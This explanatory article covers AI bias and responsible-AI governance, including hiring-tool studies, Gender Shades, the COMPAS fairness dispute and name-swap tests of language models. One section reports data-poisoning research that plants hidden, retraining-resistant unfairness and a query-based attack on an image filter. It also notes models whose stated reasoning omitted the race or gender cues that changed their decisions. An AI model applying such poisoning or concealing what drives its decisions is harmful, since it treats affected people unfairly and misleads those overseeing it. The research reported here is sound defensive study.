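# Bias, exploitation of bias and unintended side effects of AI systems as grounds for responsible AI governance

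## How cases of harm led to calls for responsible AI

Responsible AI is a set of principles, such as fairness, transparency, accountability and safety, together with the practices that organisations adopt to keep artificial intelligence from harming people. AI governance is a wider term for all the rules, roles and procedures, inside organisations and in law, that direct how people build and use AI. Both ideas became popular in the second half of the 2010s, and their advocates usually justify them by pointing to cases such as a hiring tool that marked women down, a chatbot that picked up racist phrases within a day, and a welfare agency that demanded money people did not owe. In this context, an AI system is software that infers from data how to produce predictions, scores, recommendations, decisions or content. Some of the famous cases involve simpler software that follows fixed rules, and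 these need a separate label because such software can cause harm without learning anything from data.

### From past data to a decision

Suppose a company gets 2,000 applications for an engineering job and buys a tool to screen them. Screening tools are the first algorithms that applicants encounter in the hiring process, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), and they often combine parts from several vendors. At about one résumé a second, the tool would screen all 2,000 applications in a little over half an hour.

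The tool learns from examples. In the older design, its developer collects résumés from earlier applicants and labels each one by whether the applicant was hired or promoted. A training procedure then adjusts the software until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. In effect, the software finds features of a résumé (a degree, a former employer, a turn of phrase) that went along with past success, and it combines them into a score for each new résumé. Many newer tools instead use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to grade each résumé against the job posting. For these tools, the past data is the enormous body of text the model learned from.

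This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for past success from bad ones. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. Those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African American names, a result that *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites as evidence of discrimination by human recruiters. A tool that learned from those employers' callbacks would have learned their preference too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes how this can lead to a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. The tool's choices affect who gets hired, and the record of those hires becomes the next round of training data.

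In a Harvard Business School study that *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites, 88% of executives and senior HR leaders believed that their own applicant tracking systems were unintentionally filtering out qualified candidates. This figure reflects opinion rather than measured errors, and many such systems apply fixed rules rather than machine learning. Still, the respondents had some reason to defend products they chose, which makes their doubts more credible.

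A score leads to a decision only once somebody picks a cut-off, usually a rule of the form "shortlist if the score is at least *t*". *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested how language models behave before and after that step. For a backend software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100 over 20 runs. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2, so the score responds to qualifications as it should. But the employer chooses the cut-off, and the original applicant would be shortlisted at a cut-off of 70 but not at 75.

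The researchers also found that the same score means different things coming from different models. An employer that switches supplier but keeps its old cut-off therefore changes its hiring standard, probably without noticing. When the models ranked four candidates, presented in all 24 possible orders, the order could change the result even though the candidates' qualifications stayed the same.

The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* describes the general pattern in two steps, each with its own risk. An algorithm turns data into a conclusion, and the conclusion then triggers an action. The conclusion is only probable, and it can be no more reliable or neutral than the data behind it. The action affects one person, but the correlation that prompted it describes a population, so an applicant whose résumé resembles those of employees who performed poorly may still be good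 at the job.

### Who builds, who uses, who bears the result

The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In this example the deployer is the employer, but it could also be a hospital or a public agency. The affected person here is the applicant, who chose neither the tool nor the cut-off and may not know that either exists.

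In a dispute, the parties use these roles to argue about who is to blame. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports on an applicant who sued the company and says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. In November 2026 Workday asked a federal judge in California to stop applicants from suing it as a group in the case *Mobley v. Workday*. By then more than 15,000 people had joined the part of the case that concerns age, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news report on the court filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer switches them on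 and configures them.

The judge had not ruled when that report appeared. Whichever side is right, an applicant cannot tell from the outside whether the model, the employer's settings or a recruiter produced a rejection.

### The cases behind the principles

*Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI* (Mikalef, Conboy, Lundström and colleagues, 2022), an editorial for a journal issue on the harmful side of AI, argues that the focus on responsible AI principles "largely emerged from prominent cases where negative effects have been noted". The cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew in 2016 after users taught it abusive phrases; Amazon's experimental recruiting tool; and Facebook software that tagged people as primates. The editorial adds that in most of the prominent cases of severe harm, the harm was unintended.

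The claim that cases of harm led to calls for responsible AI is plausible but somewhat thinly supported. The editorial lists cases and principles without showing that the cases led to the principles, and it also mentions other motives. One is fear of losing control to AI systems superior to humans. Another is the #MeToo movement and a wider awareness of discrimination, which drew attention to long-standing faults in technology. According to the editorial, debate about AI often follows the latest headlines. If so, the principles address the failures that journalists happened to find, and a harm that nobody has noticed is unlikely to have its own principle.

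Official texts show that harm was a large part of why governments took up responsible AI, but some governments also wanted people to buy and use the technology. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the UN's educational and scientific agency adopted in November 2021, lists the biases that AI technologies "can embed and exacerbate" among its reasons for acting. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a different emphasis. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, mentioned inequality and human rights, but it also treated trust as a condition for the spread of AI and wanted companies to compete on trustworthiness.

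### How the principles spread

By early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard, felt she was hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day", as she told the Berkman Klein Center (2020), the university's centre for internet research. She wanted a standard for comparing them, and in January 2020 she and four colleagues published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which compared 36 prominent documents and found eight common themes. Anna Jobin and colleagues had already surveyed 84 documents in 2019. The number of such documents has since passed 160, according to *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026).

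Three of these documents came from public bodies and carried more weight than most. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published the first in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on its draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the group's guidelines, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, as broken down into seven requirements. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

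The OECD followed in May 2019 with five principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the standard a month later, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by the 2024 update, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Its duties fall on "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in an AI system's life, including those who deploy it. An applicant rejected by a screening tool is only a "stakeholder" under the standard, but should get enough information to challenge the output. The 2024 update also added an explicit call for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse.

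UNESCO's recommendation had the widest reach because all 193 member states adopted it, though they apply it voluntarily. Under the recommendation, people should have an effective remedy against biased algorithmic decisions, and responsibility for a decision should always trace back to a person or an organisation. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the rights it gives to affected people and criticised the EU's draft law of the time for lacking such language.

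These lists overlap a great deal. Mikalef and colleagues use the expert group's seven requirements plus an eighth, compliance with the law, and ask what goes wrong when an organisation neglects each one. The table follows their list.

| Principle | Kind of failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | The system treats some groups worse than others without good reason. |
| Transparency | Nobody can find out why the system produced an output, so nobody can contest or correct it. |
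| Accountability | Harm occurs and each party points to another. |
| Robustness and safety | The system fails in use, or an attacker corrupts its data or steals the model. |
| Privacy and data governance | Faulty or mislabelled data gets in, or an organisation reuses personal data for purposes nobody approved. |
| Human oversight | People accept outputs unchecked, or check only the odd-looking ones. |
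| Societal and environmental well-being | The system does its job while hurting the public, its own operators or the environment. |
| Compliance with law | An automated process breaks the law, or turns an injustice into routine. |

In the usual arrangement for human oversight, AI makes the everyday decisions and people review the exceptions. Mikalef and colleagues object that the worst damage may come from an error present in every decision, which looks normal and so would be missed by a reviewer who checks only unusual cases. On data governance, they cite a Danish health project that began lawfully, with approval to collect data on four diseases. Its operators used the data for increasingly broad purposes until the whole system collapsed, including the part that had been legal from the start.

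A single case can also fall under several principles. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a rule-based program that calculated and collected supposed welfare debts, appears in the editorial under data governance, human oversight and societal well-being. An agency that wanted to avoid a similar scheme could not tell from the list which principle to start with.

### From principles to binding law

The main complaint about the principles, which even their sympathisers share, is that they are abstract and give practitioners little guidance, as Mikalef and colleagues concede. Four years later, Jafari and colleagues still describe a gap between principles and practice, and they still open with Amazon's recruiting tool. An employer can't work out from "be fair" where to set a cut-off, and it pays no fine for ignoring a voluntary principle.

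Some legislators have since turned to binding rules. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools, which test a tool's outputs for differences between groups. The European Union went much further with its AI Act, a general law on AI that the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU published in July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, the last rules for high-risk systems will take effect in August 2028, after amendments in May 2026 postponed them.

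### Three kinds of trouble and one argument

An output is biased if it differs systematically between groups in a way that is unfair by some stated standard. Exploitation of bias means deliberately using a bias in an AI system, or a predictable weakness in the people it interacts with, for gain or to cause harm. An unintended side effect is a consequence of a deployed system that was not part of its purpose, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

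A single case can involve bias, exploitation of bias and an unintended side effect. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference holds regardless of the candidate's quality. If equally good applicants should get equal scores, the evaluators are biased against people who used a different model or wrote their own applications. The preference is also a side effect, because employers don't buy screening tools to reward the use of a particular chatbot. An applicant who learns which model an evaluator favors can exploit the bias, if only mildly, by having that model write the application. These problems call for different remedies. A developer could retrain the evaluator to remove the preference, but someone would first have to think of testing for it, and applicants may find the next such preference before the developer does.

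Advocates of AI governance argue from such cases that developers and deployers should have new duties to look for harms, reduce them and answer for them. They reason that AI systems have caused serious harm through biased outputs, the exploitation of bias and unintended side effects, that developers and deployers could prevent much of it at a reasonable cost, and that existing law and commercial pressure don't make them do so.

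## What makes an output biased

People use the word "bias" for a systematic error, a difference between groups or an unfair result, and any of these can occur without the others. A screening tool that scores every applicant five points too low makes a systematic error, but no group suffers more than another. A medical tool that predicts far more breast cancer in women than in men correctly shows a large difference between groups. A hiring tool might accurately predict that applicants whom earlier employers refused to train will do worse in their first year, yet many people would think it unfair to turn them away.

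In statistics, bias means systematic error. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe it as an effect that distorts a result in a consistent direction, whereas random errors balance out on average. They warn that this statistical definition misses much of the risk.

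Under US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Data can show whether an output is wrong and whether groups differ, but a person has to choose the standard for judging whether a difference is unfair.

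### How bias gets into an output

Schwartz and colleagues sort the sources of bias into systemic, statistical and human categories. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary rules and habits of institutions, which can favour some groups even when nobody involved is prejudiced. This bias enters an AI system through the institution's records.

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is the usual example of biased output. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that the company's engineers had built software that rated applicants from one to five stars, and had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The software learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms, but they couldn't be sure that the tool would not disadvantage women in other ways, and Amazon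 dropped the project.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research in which women's résumés more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered" and men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed". A tool can pick up such patterns even when résumés don't mention sex. Dastin's account of Amazon's recruiting tool is better evidence of how bias arises than of harm to applicants, because Dastin relied on unnamed people who knew the project, Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, and outsiders never got to test it.

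Statistical bias arises when the data does not represent the people on whom the system will operate. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known evidence of this, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of all faces correctly, which a company could present as good enough to sell, but error rates varied much more between groups.

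| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Some later texts misreport the 34.7% as "34 times higher", but it is the share of darker-skinned women that IBM's product got wrong, about one in three. The ratio between that figure and the one for lighter-skinned men is above 100, but it is unreliable because 0.3% of some 385 men is a single man. The difference of 34.4 percentage points is a sounder measure.

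Most people explain these results by a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer this, because none of the companies disclosed their training data. The circumstantial evidence is decent. In two face datasets that researchers used as benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of one of them.

Default camera settings may also contribute, since they often suit lighter skin. To check whether poor photographs explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many people of each skin type. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product made errors there only on darker-skinned women. Skin colour alone does not easily explain the results for Face++, a Chinese company's product, which did as well on darker-skinned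 men as on lighter-skinned ones. These rates describe products that labelled gender in spring 2017, so they are not error rates for face recognition today.

In NIST's scheme, human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to make judgements. It affects the team that decides what to build and which data to use, as well as the recruiter who reads the score. Schwartz and colleagues caution that knowing about such biases does not give people control over them.

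Design choices can introduce bias even when the data is good and the staff are careful. Developers choose what the system predicts. One American health-care algorithm used medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Developers also choose cut-offs. Each company in *Gender Shades* had fixed the point at which a face counted as male or female, and customers could not move it to trade one kind of error for another. Document length also matters. When Wilson and Caliskan cut résumés down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%.

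### Measuring a difference between groups

The simplest measures of bias compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.6. New York City's bias audits report impact ratios.

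US agencies that enforce employment law generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in this example would fail it. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since the employer may be able to justify the practice. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to legal precedent and tradition, and notes that no empirical evidence shows 0.8 to mark unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9.

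A ratio also does not account for chance. Shortlisting 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men gives 0.6 again, but with so few people the gap could easily be luck. With 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a gap this large would arise by luck less than once in 100 times. Courts have therefore also looked at statistical significance, according to Schwartz and colleagues, though federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

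A small gap in selection rates can produce a low impact ratio when few people are selected. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the racial gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment at about 3.2 percentage points, with a callback rate of 6.5% for African American names. This gives an impact ratio of about 0.67, well under the four-fifths threshold. If the selection rates were 90% and 93.2%, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.97.

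None of these figures depends on whether the tool was right about anyone. To measure errors, a researcher has to know what happened afterwards. The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait whom the system flags as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait. An employer can seldom calculate any of these, because it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. Courts and jails keep better records of outcomes, and the best-known dispute about biased outputs concerns a tool for assessing defendants.

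### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial product that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker at the time, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others answered from criminal records. Northpointe gave reporters the basics of the formula, which include education and whether the defendant has a job, but kept the exact calculations secret.

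In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of people in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide who should stay in jail before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending and checked court and jail records for a new arrest within two years. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, using the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

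| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. False negatives mostly benefited White defendants, since the tool had rated almost half of the White reoffenders as low risk.

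Northpointe denied that ProPublica's findings "accurately reflect the outcomes from the application of the model". In a report that July, its researchers argued that the tool should be judged by what a score means to the official who reads it. COMPAS did fairly well by that test. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest, compared with 59% of White defendants with such scores. If anything, a higher score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. ProPublica also found that the tool ranked pairs of defendants about equally well in both groups, getting the order right a little over 62% of the time.

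ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed about the figures but measured fairness differently. ProPublica asked how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a bad score, while Northpointe asked how many of the people who had received a bad score reoffended.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A will reoffend, and a fifth of group B will. The tool works equally well for both groups in two respects: 70% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 70% of those who reoffend.

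| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 350 | 140 |
| All people whom the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Among people who do not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to be wrongly flagged, even though 30% of the tool's flags are wrong in both groups. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members and wrongly flags more of them. These errors are also spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

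Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, stated the relationship in general form in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Write *p* for the base rate, *v* for the predictive value and *d* for the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

If *v* and *d* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions. People with the same score should reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and people who do not reoffend should also have the same average score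 in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

A developer can still equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another measure worse. Suppose the tool still catches 70% of reoffenders in group B but raises that group's false positive rate to 30%. It would then flag 240 people wrongly and 140 rightly, so only 37% of flags in group B would be correct. The developer could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping flags 70% accurate, but the tool would then catch about 88 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 350. The impact ratio adds another conflict. If selection means not being flagged, the original tool selects 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

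The theorem explains much of the COMPAS result, but probably not all of it. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, at the averages for all defendants in ProPublica's data, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. By this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

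ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than White defendants of the same sex with a similar age, criminal history and later record. The theorem doesn't explain this gap. The formula's use of education and employment might explain it, since both differ between racial groups, but whether a court should count unemployment against a person is itself a question of fairness.

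The base rates count arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. If officers are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, then part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will repeat it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year samples. Both problems weaken the case for treating the measured base rates as facts about how the groups behave, though neither makes it possible for a tool to be fair by every measure.

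### Language models that screen résumés

Most of the recent evidence on biased outputs comes from name-swap tests of language models in hiring. These tests repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with a model in place of the employer. Since only the name changes, a consistent difference in the model's output must come from the name. The applicants are fictitious, so there is no job performance to compare with the output. The tests can therefore measure selection rates and scores, but not false positives or predictive value.

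The older results mostly resemble human discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure their similarity. They put names on more than 500 real résumés, compared them with job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. The models favored White names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, and they favored male names in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. In tests that compared Black men with White men, the models favored White men every time.

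When chat models released since 2024 show racial or gender bias in hiring decisions, it tends to favour Black applicants and women. Gao and colleagues had 14 models decide whether to invite applicants to a phone screen, using about 24,000 pairs of profiles per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in a small Llama model. Of the twelve later models that the researchers tested for gender, ten favoured women and none significantly favoured men.

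Other tests of recent models found bias in the same direction. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 had a significant preference for women. The impact ratio for men was about 0.76, which would fail the four-fifths rule. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports gender bias in five of seven models, always in favour of women. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences in interview rates of up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

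Some of the newest tests detect no bias. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports no significant effect of demographic cues on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol produce. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications that differed only by name in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

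### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of software. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which measure similarity between texts. Chat models go through further training that shapes how they answer people, and their developers have good reason to use it to counter racism and sexism. Gao and colleagues think this training first removed the old bias, then overcorrected, and has since moved closer to neutral. Their results for OpenAI models fit this explanation. The racial gap favored White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and was undetectable in 2026. The explanation is a reasonable guess, but they did not test the training itself, and their evidence for the older bias comes from a single model.

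The choice of names can change which group a model appears to favor. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black names, to mirror the make-up of the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, and Black names were favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This suggests that the models were partly responding to how rare a name was. A real applicant rejected for having a rare name is harmed either way, but a developer who mistook the problem for racial preference might apply the wrong remedy.

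A name is also only one cue to a person's group. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, and that even the direction of the bias could depend on the cue. Other work cited there found that models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. A model that slightly prefers Black names could therefore still rate someone lower for writing in African American English.

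Removing names from résumés does not prevent bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found differences between groups across 18 models even with anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks found a racial gap when they added alumni network memberships to résumés, using historically Black colleges for some candidates and mostly White ones for others. Because college might also signal prestige or region, they used a separate set of texts to find the direction in the model's internal activity that separates Black from White people, then held the activity at the midpoint of that direction while the model read the résumés. The college gap shrank considerably, which is fairly good evidence that it was due to race.

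Bias also depends heavily on the format of the task. When Rozado asked the models to score each résumé alone, women's advantage became negligible, and no model showed a significant gap. A tiny preference can decide a choice between two near-equal candidates while barely moving a score out of ten. *Small Changes, Big Impact* likewise found that models agreed more closely on which groups came out ahead when they compared candidates directly than when they scored them. An employer that tests its tool by scoring résumés one at a time, then uses it to choose between finalists, could miss the bias.

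The order of the candidates mattered even more than their gender. Rozado's models picked whichever candidate came first in 63.5% of cases.

Simple tests may also miss bias that appears under more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks began with a test in which instructions against discrimination kept bias close to zero. They then added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model's preference for Black candidates rose from 2% to 11%, despite the instructions. With details about Meta, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

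The gaps persisted after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause. Job advertisements can also contribute to bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered wording of postings in male-dominated fields.

An employer may not be able to detect such bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when they changed only the candidate's race or gender. Race and gender did not appear in the model's stated reasoning for any of them.

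Random variation is a different reason for some caution about the null results from the newest models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* found that changing a candidate's demographic details altered the shortlist about as much as rerunning the same model, or less. Variation on that scale can hide a real bias, and the paper warns against reading its results as proof that there is none. The variation is also a problem for applicants, though it affects all groups alike.

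Wilson, Kang and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten tests on ten leading models. The tests detected bias but mostly disagreed about which models were more biased. They agreed only on age bias, and that agreement disappeared under stricter checks. An employer who wants the least biased model can therefore get different answers from different tests, and a vendor can pick the test that makes its own product look best.

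## How bias in AI systems is exploited

In the strict sense, exploiting a bias means deliberately doing something that depends on that bias. People also use "exploitation of bias" loosely for many other cases, such as a vendor picking whichever audit makes its product look best. That vendor is taking advantage of a disagreement between tests, which isn't quite the same as exploiting a bias.

Practices that meet both conditions take three forms, depending on who exploits what.

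| Who exploits | What they exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, such as users, applicants or attackers | A bias in the system, or an opening through which they can create one | Attackers corrupt the data from which a model learns, so that it treats one group worse |
| The deployer | Differences between people that the system can detect | A company offers a worker less because its system predicts that the worker will accept less |
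| The developer or deployer, by means of the system | A predictable weakness in the people it deals with | A lender's system finds people in financial distress and offers them ruinous loans |

In the last row, unlike the others, "bias" means a flaw in human judgement. A system that relies on such a flaw to manipulate its users may treat every group alike.

### Users who taught a chatbot abuse

Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay over its abusive messages within 16 hours of releasing it on Twitter in March 2016. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", PCWorld reported. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

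The users clearly acted on purpose, but it is less clear that they exploited a bias. Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If Tay learned the phrases and used them on people who had never asked for them, the users had created a bias that harmed others. If it only repeated what people typed, bias was not involved. The public record doesn't show which happened. Tay is therefore only fair evidence that people can make a public system biased, though it is good evidence that they will attack one within hours of its release.

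### Attacks on fairness

An attacker might try to corrupt a system that scores people by adding misleading examples to the data from which the model learns, a method called data poisoning. Most research on poisoning concerns attacks that make a model less accurate, which its operator would probably notice. An attack on fairness aims to widen the gap between groups while leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged.

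Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested such an attack on several standard datasets and types of model. A small share of corrupted data considerably widened the gap between groups, in some tests to the largest value the measure allows, with little loss of accuracy. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the attack. Chan and Tong also proved that, for one simple type of model, an attacker who could add unlimited data could make the output depend on group membership alone. This is a theoretical worst case, since a real attacker would have a limit.

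Making a model fairer can also make it easier to attack. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) describes tests on data about the COMPAS risk scores, using models trained under a rule that limited the difference between groups. Corrupted data did more damage when the rule was stricter. The corrupted examples exaggerated the difference between the groups, and the training procedure then lowered accuracy for all of them to equalise them, with the largest loss for the majority group. This risk is a reason to protect the data behind a fair model especially well, but it hardly justifies leaving models unfair.

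Luo and Shu (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias* that unfairness planted in a model could survive later retraining. Fairness tests on normal data could also miss it, because it appeared only under conditions the attacker had chosen.

These attacks all require some control over how a model learns. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) examines whether an outsider could exploit a bias that a finished model already had. Without altering the model, Cerreta and Costa used the responses of a publicly available filter for sexually explicit images to sort faces into two ethnic groups. Their best attempt sorted 86% of the faces correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Sorting by age or gender was much less accurate, at around 65%.

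It is debatable whether this counts as exploiting bias in the sense of an unfair output, because the filter might work equally well for everyone and still contain information about ethnicity. In a companion test, Cerreta and Costa got a digit-reading model, which had no demographic bias to exploit, to tell letters apart. They therefore expect that removing bias from the training data would stop some attacks of this kind but not others. The harm is also fairly limited for now, since somebody who wants to sort faces by ethnicity can build a tool to do it. The attacker gains free use of another company's system and somebody else to blame. The search also took up to tens of millions of queries, so an operator could presumably make the attack much harder by capping or monitoring queries, though the researchers did not test this.

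All four of these results come from researchers' own experiments, three of them on models the researchers had trained or modified for the purpose. They show that the attacks are possible but provide very little evidence of how often anyone tries them.

### Applicants who write with the employer's model

Many job applicants now write their applications with a language model, and some employers screen applications with one. If a model rates its own writing higher than other text, an applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer has an advantage.

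*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. Each model rewrote only the summary at the top of a résumé, then chose between its version and the human one. With writing quality held constant, the major models chose their own version more often by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chose its own version about 91% of the time.

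The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gains were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

These figures probably overstate the advantage in real hiring. The evaluating models were given only the two summaries and could compare only their wording, whereas a real screening tool also has work history and qualifications. The preference was also much less consistent when the competing summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to Llama's, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over those of other models.

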